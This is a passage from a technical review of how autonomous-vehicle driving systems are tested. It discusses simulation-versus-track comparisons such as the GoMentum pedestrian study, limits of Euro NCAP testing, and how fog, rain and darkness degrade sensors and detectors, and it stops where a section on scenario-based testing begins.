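The main controlled comparison of simulation and track testing is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which used a full-size car and a single kind of encounter. The researchers worked at GoMentum Station in Concord, California, a test site with 19 miles of road and 48 intersections. They recorded lidar and camera data while driving around part of the site, and built a detailed copy of that part in a simulator. The car was a 2018 Lincoln running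 Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

In the encounter, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then walks on. Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run counted as unsafe if the center of the car came within 2.5 meters of the center of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 meters from the car's center, so at that threshold the center of a pedestrian directly ahead is only 40 centimeters from the bumper. The center of a pedestrian directly beside the car is 1.55 meters from its side, and some of the runs counted as unsafe were not near-collisions.

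The team simulated 1,294 cases, and about 26 (2%) were unsafe. They chose seven for the track: two that were unsafe, three that were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two that were comfortably safe. They left out another group of unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian set off late, because these were hard to stage with the track equipment.

A battery-powered pulley system moved the dummy across the road. The team wanted to trigger the dummy when the car reached a set distance, but the equipment could not do this. Instead, they started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half a day for about 25 runs.

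The results cover 23 runs. In the eight runs of the two unsafe cases, the car behaved unsafely five times (62.5%) and hit the dummy once. In the 15 runs of the five safe cases, it behaved safely 14 times (93.3%). The paper describes these as percentages of test cases, but they are percentages of runs, which matters because there were only seven cases.

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to nearly 100% for the second. These intervals are very wide, but the simulator still did better than guessing. If its predictions were unrelated to what happened on the track, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

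Runs of the same case are not independent, though. Three of the seven cases produced at least one unsafe run, including both that were unsafe in simulation. Two cases picked at random would both be among those three one time in seven. So the experiment is decent evidence that simulation can help testers find unsafe cases, but it gives little indication of how often.

The 93.3% is also easy to misread, because safe cases far outnumbered unsafe ones. If both percentages held for all 1,294 simulated cases, about 16 of the 26 cases that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 that were safe in simulation. Most of the cases that were unsafe on the track would therefore have passed in simulation. The true number is probably lower than 85, since the one unsafe run came from a case that the team had picked for being close to the boundary between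 safe and unsafe. The two comfortably safe cases had no unsafe runs, but they had only five runs between them, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Results also varied widely between runs of the same case. In one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters over five runs. In another, it was 5.85 meters in simulation but 1.94 meters in the first run on the track, a very near miss. The hand-operated trigger and GPS errors in the car's starting position may explain some of these differences.

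To separate such errors from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings they had achieved on the track. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 units. This measures the worst mismatch between two paths, with one unit equal to a meter or a second. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4 units. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope.

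### Later comparisons

Comparisons like this are still rare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality, and only eight reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a human took over. Far more compared sensor data or driving paths. The review recommends matching simulated runs with physical ones and counting cases of both false confidence (passing in simulation but failing in reality) and false alarm (the reverse).

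Lambertenghi and colleagues found both kinds, although with a small robot car driving around fixed obstacles indoors. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other was a system of separate modules that located obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor. Each drove in the real world and in simulation. The real car also drove with simulated sensor data, and in "mixed reality", where the researchers inserted simulated objects into the data from its real sensors. These are the failed runs in the three most revealing comparisons:

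| Driving system and course | Real world | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any of the setups. Simulation therefore matched reality on the easier course but not on the harder one, where testers most need it to be accurate. The researchers then gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, and the real car completed all eight runs on the harder course. Its earlier failures had come from sensing, which the simulator had made too easy. A team that track-tested only the cases that failed in simulation would have missed these failures.

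*Cam2Sim* (2026) also found that the quality of the simulated images affects test results. With only three runs per setup, its driving system never completed the test scenario in an ordinary simulator, but always did when the images came from a neural reconstruction of the scene.

Results like these are one reason to keep using tracks even when most testing is virtual. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that developers need physical tests to validate their simulations and should also validate the track equipment, including the targets and measuring instruments.

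### Consumer-rating tests

Most public track-test procedures were not designed for self-driving cars. Consumer-rating programs test driver assistance and emergency braking in kinds of crashes that are common or severe, that current technology can prevent or soften, and that track equipment can stage. The tests are also meant to help buyers tell cars apart, a purpose that does not require the tests to represent traffic. Schnelle and colleagues explain that such a test should not be so easy that every car passes or so hard that none does.

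Euro NCAP divides each scenario into a grid, for example by the car's speed and the part of its front that would hit the target. The manufacturer predicts the result in every cell. Euro NCAP then picks cells at random for the laboratory to check, usually three to five from the main part of the grid and two from an extended part with more variation. If the car does worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

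Waymo put its ADS through some of the hardest tests from Euro NCAP and from NHTSA's draft procedures. The car did not touch a target in any run, but in several tests the intended emergency never happened. In one, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before it went behind the cars, and the ADS slowed down in advance.

To create the emergency, the team parked two more vehicles and blocked the gaps underneath. The car was also slowing for a nearby intersection, so they deleted part of the intersection and its stop sign from the car's digital map, and covered the signs on the track. In a cut-in test, they reduced the gap from 7.5 meters to 3. Even after such changes, none of the tests against other cars had a high probability of severe injury, mainly because of equipment limits. For instance, the platform under the target car could not brake harder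 than about 0.5 g repeatedly.

A car that slows down early is driving well, but it has not shown that it can handle the emergency. Schnelle and colleagues conclude that such tests are far from sufficient for an ADS, and that passing them unmodified may create false confidence. They also warn that a special map for the track could unintentionally distort the results. Waymo has a stake in this argument, since it proposes its own program of simulation and road testing as the alternative, but it is also playing down its own perfect score.

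### Why a pass does not carry over to the road

A dummy follows its script whatever the car does. In the GoMentum run that ended in a collision, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated. A real pedestrian might have stepped back, waved the car through, or hurried across and made things worse. The script can also make a test too easy, because the car may react early enough to remove the conflict, as happened in Waymo's tests. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this "closed-loop drift" and proposes a simulation method in which the other road users adjust their movements to keep the planned conflict in place. This helps testers stage the intended emergency, but it does not reproduce how people behave on a street.

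Tracks are also tidier and slower than most roads. The part of GoMentum that Fremont and colleagues used had fresh pavement, clear lane markings and a speed limit below 30 mph. Euro NCAP's standard conditions are a dry surface with good grip, no rain, visibility of over a kilometer, no driving toward a low sun, and no bridges or overhead signs along the route. Its laboratories do not normally stage head-on crashes, or crossing traffic faster than 60 km/h, because the target platforms cannot handle them or because of the risk of injury or damage. The independent track tests therefore leave out some of the most violent crashes, and the manufacturer supplies simulations or its own track data instead.

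Track tests also use few runs, so they can miss even frequent failures. A car that hits the target in one run in five would be terrible on a real street, but under Euro NCAP's retest rule it would still pass a single check about 93% of the time, and all three checks in a scenario about 80% of the time. In the GoMentum case with the very near miss, the other two of the three runs were safe, so the case would have looked fine if the team had skipped the first run. Even a few hundred clean runs would only bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to about 1%, by the 3/n calculation.

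Testers also have to think of a hazard before they can stage it. Fremont and colleagues thoroughly searched the possible settings of their three numbers and found a pattern of unsafe cases too irregular for a few hand-picked tests to reveal. But no setting of those numbers produces a pedestrian who turns back, or a second pedestrian who steps out behind the first.

Finally, developers can tune a car to a published test. Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance and automated driving, told Auto Express that some manufacturers had been doing this, although others design for real roads. He said that when his team moved the test car slightly to the left or right, or placed another car next to the target, the change had a "tremendous effect" on performance. A car whose result depends on such details has been fitted to the test, and its rating overstates how well it would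 handle the same situation on a road.

In response, Euro NCAP added variations to its tests in 2026. The target may move faster or slower than usual, start from a different place or stand at a different angle, or a human may steer the test car instead of a robot. Euro NCAP picks one variation at random for each scenario. This should make it harder to tune a car to the tests, but the list of variations is also public, including the exact speed changes. The variations are worth only a tenth of the points in the tests against cars and motorcycles, and a car that fails a test with the variation can repeat it without the variation and still earn the remaining points.

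Checking a system on real roads is another way to make tuning harder. *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that Euro NCAP will now check on real roads how accurately cars display speed limits. This works for speed limit signs, but testers can't use it to check how a car responds to a child running into the road.

### What a failure on the track shows

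All these objections apply to passes, and a failure is much stronger evidence. Suppose a good system fails a staged hazard once in 1,000 runs and a bad system fails it once in 10. A single pass hardly distinguishes them, because the good system passes 99.9% of the time and the bad one 90%. But the bad system is 100 times as likely to fail. It would take about 44 independent passes to offset the evidence from one failure.

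A failure also gives engineers something to investigate. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of their six unsafe runs to see what Apollo had been doing. In four of them, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. These diagnoses are tentative, and Apollo 3.5 was already an old version at the time, but each is specific enough for a developer to start working on.

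Some failures on a track are caused by the test setup. The dummy may not look human enough to the sensors, the trigger may come late, or the testers may have staged a collision that no driver could have avoided. The team has to rule these out before blaming the driving system. After a failure in simulation, they have more to rule out because the car is also a model. In the experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the camera network failed all five simulated runs of a course that the real car completed every time.

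Even when a track test reveals a genuine failure in the system, it does not give a crash rate, because it does not measure how often the same situation occurs on real roads. For example, a test with a dummy on a pulley cannot show how often real pedestrians hesitate in front of turning cars.

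## Experiments in fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness

Track tests, including Euro NCAP's, mostly take place in good weather. Robotaxis have also done limited driving in bad weather, because commercial services operate mainly in warm cities with clear skies, as Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Fog-FWL*. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with experiments, but most test a sensor or detection software rather than a whole car. They measure how well a system detects its surroundings, which is only part of what determines whether a car crashes.

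### What each condition does to the sensors

Darkness impairs cameras because they depend on light from other sources. It does not affect lidar or radar, which send out their own signals.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Returns fade faster still, and droplets create false points | Almost no effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur or hide objects | Weaker returns and false points | Some signal loss and false detections in heavy rain |
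| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow hides lane markings | False points from flakes | Little effect until snow builds up on the sensor |
| Glare | Overexposed areas hide whatever is in them | Some extra noise from direct sun | No effect |
| Darkness | Noisy or blurred images | No effect | No effect |

Fog has the simplest mathematics. Its droplets scatter light, so some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight arrives in its place as a gray veil. Koschmieder's law, the standard formula, combines the two effects:

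I = J · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd))

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance. The extinction coefficient β measures how thick the fog is. The fog adds the same amount of light to an object and to the background just behind it, so the difference in brightness between them is exp(−βd) times what it would be in clear air.

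A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so the return from an object falls to exp(−2βd) of its strength in clear air. With β = 0.06 per meter, a car 50 meters away keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of its contrast in the camera image, while its lidar return falls to exp(−6), or about 0.25%. At 25 meters, the figures are 22% and 5%.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, which makes it about 3/β, or 50 meters in this example.

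A lidar can detect very faint returns, so it may still detect a car when fog has removed most of the signal. The bigger problem is that fog also reflects the pulse. Lidars typically report only the two or three strongest peaks along each ray, and a thick patch of fog near the sensor can produce stronger peaks than the car behind it. Ikeda and colleagues measured this with a fog machine in a parking lot, using parked cars only 10 to 20 meters from the lidar. When the fog removed between 30% and 60% of the cars' signal, the true return was among the three strongest peaks for 65.8% of the rays, and an ordinary lidar would have discarded it for the others. When the fog removed more than 60%, the share fell to 34.9%.

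Fog has little effect on radar. Radar waves are about 4 millimeters long and fog droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimeter across, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) therefore left the radar data unchanged in the simulated fog of *FogDrive*. However, radar captures much less detail and can perform poorly on small or distant objects.

Rain is harder to put into a formula, because its effects include leaving drops on the sensor and changing how a wet coat reflects the signal. Studies also differ on which sensor works best in rain. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, conclude from earlier experiments that radar is generally more robust to rain than cameras or lidar. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, found that rain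 degraded their radar slightly more than their lidar in relative terms, while fog degraded the lidar far more.

### How testers get bad weather

Researchers who record bad weather on real roads get real fog and traffic, but they can't control how thick the fog is or what else changes with it. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out that fog tends to empty the streets, so foggy recordings also contain fewer cars and pedestrians.

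Testers can also use a computer to add weather to clear recordings or simulated scenes. This lets them compare the same street without fog and with fog of any density. The result is only as realistic as the equations that model the weather, and the people in the scene still behave as they would in sunshine.

In a fog or rain chamber, the water and the sensor are real and the tester sets the intensity, but the scene is usually a dummy or a parked car a few tens of meters away. Testers can also drive a car on a wet, icy or dark track, which tests the brakes and tires too but allows far fewer runs than computer simulation does.

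### A detector trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (November 2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues tested five object detectors, which are neural networks that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They trained the detectors on 12,424 daytime images taken in clear weather from BDD100K, a large collection of video from moving cars. Without further training, they then tested the detectors on 3,134 images from ACDC, a collection recorded in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

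The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. It rises when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one closely enough. The table gives each detector's score in clear weather and the percentage it lost in each condition.

| Detector | Score in clear weather | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
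| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector performed worst at night. DETR, which was already poor in clear weather, had the largest drop, at 62.9%. YOLO11m, the best in clear weather, fell from 0.68 to 0.32.

These averages exaggerate the effect on the most common road users. They give equal weight to cars, people, buses and trucks, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score at night fell by 22% for cars, 35% for people and 91% for trucks. If each class is weighted by its number of objects, the overall drop is about 26% instead of 54%.

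The comparison also uses clear and bad-weather images from different collections, so the places and traffic differ as well as the weather. ACDC's own clear-weather images, which match its bad-weather ones, would have made a better baseline. The lack of any loss in fog is especially hard to interpret because nobody measured how thick ACDC's fog was.

Mahin and colleagues deliberately left bad weather out of the training images and used only cameras, so their experiment tests only how well clear-weather training carries over to other conditions. It does not show how a robotaxi would perform, because a developer would train the car on night driving and add lidar and radar to its cameras.

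The study also checked calibration, meaning whether a detector's confidence matches how often it is right. If a detector draws 100 boxes with 80% confidence in each, about 80 should be correct. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy never exceeded about 2 percentage points. Faster R-CNN's gap was 20 points in clear weather and 28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night.

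The YOLO result doesn't cover missed pedestrians, because calibration applies only to the boxes that a detector draws. A missed pedestrian has no box and no confidence score, so even a well-calibrated detector can't warn the car about them. YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than in clear weather, even though the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%.

### Synthetic fog

Unlike ACDC, FogDrive keeps everything in a scene the same except the fog. Panwar and colleagues recorded 666 scenes of 20 seconds each in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each one in clear air and in three densities of fog. They then compared ways of detecting vehicles in the camera images. A detector trained and tested in clear air scored 0.69.

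| Detector | Light fog (165 m visibility) | Moderate fog (100 m) | Dense fog (50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Same detector, with software removing the fog first (best result) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Trained on fog of the same density | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The detector trained on clear images lost between 19% and 61% of its score in fog, and training on fog recovered nearly all of it. The detector trained on moderate fog even beat the clear-air score. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the fog hiding distracting background while leaving the labeled vehicles, all within 100 meters, barely visible. In dense fog, the detector missed 75% of vehicles without fog training and 41% with it.

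Training can't make up for light that never reaches the sensor. In the dense fog, the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 meters, a distance a car covers in 1.3 seconds at 60 mph. The researchers limited their lidar tests to objects within 40 meters. Their lidar detectors scored between 0.72 and 0.78 in dense fog, but those scores don't measure how well the detectors would spot a stopped truck 60 meters ahead.

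Adding radar to cameras and lidar raised the score only slightly, from 0.768 to 0.778 in light fog and from 0.655 to 0.663 in dense fog. Radar did not help more as the fog thickened. A real radar could well help more than the simulated one, which faced forward, covered only 43% of the objects and gave no information about how strongly each object reflected. The experiment can't test whether fog affects radar, because the researchers assumed that it does not. FogDrive also has no labeled pedestrians or cyclists.

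In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) added fog with a visibility of about 25 meters to real images from Waymo's public dataset. A detector trained on clear images found 36% of the objects within 100 meters in clear images, but only 8% in the foggy ones. A detector trained on that fog found 23% in the foggy images, but only 22% in clear ones. Chaar and Weidl suggest giving a car several detectors, each trained for a different visibility. The car would then have to measure the fog correctly to choose the right one.

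Studies use the same names for these fog levels but define them differently. "Moderate fog" means 100 meters of visibility in FogDrive, 150 meters in the study by Mohamed and Huang, and about 50 meters in the one by Chaar and Weidl. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, describe the same problem in tests that degrade images artificially. Two widely used programs both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but the same level produces a different amount of blur in each.

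The cause of a distortion matters as well as its strength. At night, a camera may need a longer exposure, which blurs a running child but leaves a parked car sharp. A program that blurs the whole image equally produces a similar-looking picture, but a detector that works on such pictures may still miss the child.

Results like FogDrive's also don't show whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog, because the same equations produced the training and test images. Mohamed and Huang tested this with Clear2Fog, their software for adding fog to clear recordings. They applied it to 270,000 images from the Waymo dataset, trained some detectors on the foggy versions and others on the originals, and tested all of them on 1,140 images of real fog. The detectors trained on clear images scored 0.065 on average. Those trained on synthetic fog scored 0.063 if all the fog had the same density, and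 0.059 if the density varied. The synthetic fog gave no advantage, although all of these scores are very low and the test images came from a different region than the training images.

Mohamed and Huang then trained the network in two stages, first on synthetic fog and then on a small set of real foggy images. Training on the real images alone gave a score of 0.255. Adding the synthetic stage lowered the score slightly at the usual training settings, to 0.245 or 0.249, but raised it slightly, to 0.257 or 0.261, when they made the network adapt ten times faster in the second stage.

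The best result in that comparison, 0.267, came from an older collection of synthetic fog, although 22 volunteers found Clear2Fog's version more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. So fog that looks realistic to people may not be the most useful for training a detector, and nobody can judge a synthetic weather test by its appearance alone. A high score in synthetic fog is evidence about real fog only if someone has compared the two, which is the general problem of simulation fidelity.

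### Chambers and tracks

Weihmayr and colleagues tested radar and lidar in rain and fog in a hall at CARISSMA, a research center in Ingolstadt, Germany. They placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 meters and recorded it for five seconds at each. The rain fell at 16 and 98 millimeters per hour, and the fog reduced visibility to 20 and 6 meters. Heavy rain added radar detections within about 15 meters of the car, so more detections did not mean a better view of the pedestrian. At 15 meters, both sensors also gave unusually erratic readings, which the researchers traced to an irregular patch of rain there.

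Such irregularities are common, and the actual rain intensity may differ from the setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from two European facilities. At CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimeters per hour produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At PAVIN, a fog and rain chamber in France, a setting of 175 produced about 139. A sensor that passes at a setting of 50 millimeters per hour may therefore have been tested at less than two-thirds of that intensity.

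Heavier artificial rain does not always make a test harder. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 millimeters per hour. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the size of the drops and where they fell. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that droplet size also affects lidar detection in fog, so two fogs with the same visibility can be different tests.

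Tests of whole cars measure outcomes closer to real crashes. In 2021, AAA, the American motoring organization, drove cars with automatic emergency braking toward a stopped vehicle in simulated rain. The cars hit it in 33% of runs at 35 mph (AAA, *Rained Out*) and 17% at 25 mph (Michigan Business Network, *Rained Out*, 2021). Cars with lane-keeping systems left their lane in 69% of runs.

These were driver assistance systems that are now several years old, so the percentages don't apply to a robotaxi. The simulated rain also didn't affect braking. CarPro, a car-buying website, explains that a nozzle above the windshield sprayed the glass and that no water reached the road or the tires. The cars would have needed more distance to stop on a wet road.

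The US Federal Highway Administration sponsored track tests that did include the road surface. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, describes tests carried out between 2019 and 2021 on wet pavement, in sun glare and night glare, and on snow and ice. The tasks included keeping to a lane, changing lanes at roadworks and detecting a stopped soft dummy car on an icy road. In the summer tests, the effect of the weather was inconsistent across vehicles and tasks. One car veered into the barrels at the roadworks in baseline conditions, before the testers added any bad weather. Because the results were so uneven, a pass by one car or on one task is weak evidence about another.

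### Misses that come in a row

A detection score gives every labeled object equal weight, so a parked car across the street counts as much as one stopped directly ahead. YOLO11m missed 45% of the labeled people even in clear daylight, but many people in street images are far away or partly hidden, so many of those misses may be harmless. The score therefore can't be converted into a crash rate, and even a detector with a high score may make a few deadly misses.

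A tracker stores objects that the detector has recently detected, so driving software does not depend on any single image. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches another that has stopped. The tracker retains the stopped car through brief gaps in detection but drops it after nine consecutive misses. Five further misses then lead to a crash.

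Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the car in a given 14 frames in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. A developer who assumed independence would conclude that detecting the car in 90% of frames is more than good enough.

But the fog, dark paint and awkward angle that caused one miss are usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each miss, the next frame is also a miss 95% of the time. The detector can still miss 10% of frames overall, but the chance of missing all 14 becomes 0.1 × 0.95¹³, or about 5%. In the extreme case, a detector that detects nine out of ten stopped cars in every frame and never detects the tenth also misses 10% of frames overall, but its chance of missing a car in all 14 is 10%.

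Errors in measuring an object's position can persist in the same way. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) argues that a system that overestimates a distance in one frame will probably overestimate it in the next. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for sensing software, describes how a series of position errors, which rain or snow could cause, could make the car misjudge an oncoming vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it.

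*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how missed detections affect collisions, using simulated cars that followed another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Raising a detector's average from 90% to 95% by fixing scattered misses may therefore not prevent any collisions.

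Tests on video can measure the length of a gap, which tests on separate still images can't, but their frame counts overstate the evidence. Ikeda and colleagues describe the frames within each sequence of their data as strongly correlated. The data contain 7,527 frames from 58 sequences, all recorded in a parking lot. If a system made no errors on them, the 3/n limit would be 0.04% with n as the number of frames, but about 5% with n as the number of sequences. The second figure is closer to the truth but still too low, because the sequences cover only eight arrangements of parked cars.

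### Braking, combinations and decisions

Weather affects the road as well as the sensors, so a test of the sensors alone can't show how fast a car can safely drive. Suppose a car can detect a stopped vehicle 36 meters away, the limit of the lidar in FogDrive's dense fog, and takes half a second to react. If it brakes at 7 meters per second squared on dry asphalt, it can stop in time from about 43 mph. On ice, braking at 1 meter per second squared, it can stop in time only from about 18 mph or less.

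Bad conditions also occur together. On a wet road at night, darkness, drops on the lens, oncoming headlights and their reflections in the asphalt all degrade the camera's image, while the tires have less grip. Most tests vary one condition at a time. Becker and colleagues' benchmark, for example, applies a single degradation to each image. Testing every combination is rarely practical, and testers can't predict the combined loss by adding up the separate ones. Radar may make up for a camera in the dark, for instance, but not if snow has covered the radar.

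Weather also changes how people behave in traffic. Pedestrians hurry across the road in a downpour with their heads down, and other drivers see the car later than usual. Weihmayr and colleagues note that crashes between human drivers and pedestrians or cyclists are disproportionately common in rain and fog. When researchers add fog to a sunny recording by computer, the sensor data changes, but the people in the recording still behave as they did in the sun.

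Some benchmarks now score the car's decisions instead of its detections. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, corrupted recorded camera and lidar data to imitate fog, rain, snow, darkness, excess brightness and motion blur, then measured how often the driving software's planned path would have led to a collision. This measure is more relevant to safety because it ignores missed detections that would not have changed the car's path. But the recorded traffic can't react to the car, and the corruption is again synthetic.

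A system can also detect a hazard correctly and respond badly, as Apollo did at GoMentum when it kept switching between yielding and going first. Bad weather adds more decisions, such as whether standing water is a puddle or a flood. This kind of mistake was behind a Waymo recall over flooded roads. A detection benchmark would not reveal it, because the car can detect the water and still misjudge it.

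### Staying out of bad weather

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that a self-driving car doesn't have to drive in every kind of weather. A robotaxi company can keep its cars in the garage during freezing fog, when a human commuter may feel obliged to drive. If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow and any fog with visibility below 100 meters, poor results in those conditions no longer count against the system. The operational distribution also excludes those hours, which may be very few in a dry city.

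The restriction works only if the car can detect when it has reached the limit. Operators can use a forecast to keep the fleet off the road on a snowy day, but the forecast won't show a fog bank in one valley or a patch of ice under a bridge. The car needs to measure visibility, rain and grip where it is, and preferably some way ahead. ROADVIEW, a four-year European research project that presented its results in August 2026, worked on visibility detection, road grip estimation and weather-dependent speed control. It also used roadside sensors to warn cars of conditions they could not yet detect, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*.

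The car must also detect when its sensors no longer work properly. This is difficult because a blinded sensor can look like an empty road, with the detector reporting nothing in either case. Confidence scores don't help, since a missed object has none. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) explains that checking for missed objects requires a redundant source of sensor data. If radar reports something 60 meters ahead and the lidar has returned nothing from beyond 36 meters, the car has reason to slow down. A car that relies on cameras alone has to infer from the images themselves that they have become unreliable. How well Tesla's driver assistance does this in low visibility is a central question in a federal investigation.

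Bad-weather detectors make errors, and the bad weather they miss adds to the residual risk. Suppose, with made-up figures, that fog reduces visibility below the permitted limit during 1% of a city's driving hours, and that the cars fail to notice it 5% of the time. They spend 0.05% of their hours driving in fog that they were supposed to avoid. If they crash 100 times as often in such fog as in permitted weather, this adds about 5% to the fleet's total crash rate. If they miss the fog half of the time, it adds about 50%. A developer who excludes fog from the ODD therefore still has to test in fog, both to measure how often the car notices it and to find out what happens when it doesn't.

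Weather can change during a trip, and a car that stops in a traffic lane in thick fog endangers the drivers behind it. The car has to slow down early enough to stop within the distance it can see, with the grip available, and then find a safe place to pull over. Most weather benchmarks do not test this transition. FogDrive, for example, keeps the fog at one density throughout each 20-second scene. The Federal Highway Administration's winter tests did include a change of surface, in which the cars crossed a clear intersection and continued onto a snowy road with tire ruts. One car drifted to the right as it did so.

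## Scenario-based testing: choosing the situations that matter

Testers cannot stage every situation, and waiting to meet the rare dangerous ones on the road could take years. In scenario-based testing, the developer picks situations likely to cause trouble and tests the automated driving system (ADS) in them, mostly in simulation. This can expose faults quickly, but whether it also shows how often the car will crash depends on how the developer chose the situations.

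### From a crash report to a verdict

Testers begin by collecting situations. Police reports show which kinds of crash happen, but contain little about the seconds before them. Dash cams and instrumented cars record speeds and distances, including in near misses. Engineers add hazards they expect to trouble their own system, such as low sun shining into a camera. One situation in the collection might be a car pulling out of a parking space in front of the ADS vehicle.

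Testers next set a range for each condition that can vary. The ADS vehicle might travel at 15 to 30 mph and be 5 to 40 meters away when the other car starts to move, and a van might or might not block the view. Recorded traffic is the best guide to these ranges. Testers waste runs on events that never happen if the ranges are too wide, and miss some real events if they are too narrow.

Testers pick concrete cases from these ranges. They can space the values evenly, draw them at random in proportion to their frequency in traffic, or have software search for values that lead to a collision. They then run each case, often several times, and may repeat some on a track to check the simulator.

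Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. If the car pulls out 5 meters ahead of an ADS vehicle traveling at 30 mph and there is no room to swerve, no driver could avoid a collision, because stopping takes more than 10 meters even with instant hard braking. A crash in that case is not a sign of bad driving. One solution is to run the same case with a reference driver model, which simulates a competent human driver, and to count a crash as a failure only if the model avoids crashing.

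### Coverage and the growth of cases

Suppose a team has 14 scenarios and picks 50 concrete cases of each. It tests every case in 60 combinations of light and weather, and runs each combination three times because the system may not behave the same way twice:

14 × 50 × 60 × 3 = 126,000 runs

This would take ten years of working days on a track at the pace of the GoMentum experiment, about 25 runs in half a day, even if the testers could choose the weather. A simulator makes it feasible, but one more variable with ten values, such as the color of a pedestrian's coat, raises the total to 1.26 million runs. Three runs per combination are also very few, since a system that crashes one time in five will get through all three about half the time.

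Testers can't run every possible scenario, so they measure coverage, the share of a list of possibilities that their tests include. The list may contain scenario types or combinations of parameter values. A common shortcut is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different parameters appears in at least one test. For a cut-in with four parameters and ten values of each, this takes 100 cases instead of 10,000. But those 100 cases include only a tenth of the possible three-way combinations, so they would probably miss a failure that requires one particular combination of gap, speed and lane-change time.

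Coverage figures also depend on how finely the testers divide the range of possible values. Ten gaps between 5 and 50 meters cover 100% of a list with 5-meter steps but only 22% of a list with 1-meter steps. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrariness as one reason that coverage is a poor guide to when testing is complete. Tests also need to cover different road layouts. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps. A tester who picks routes at random will therefore rarely test one.

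### Searching for failures

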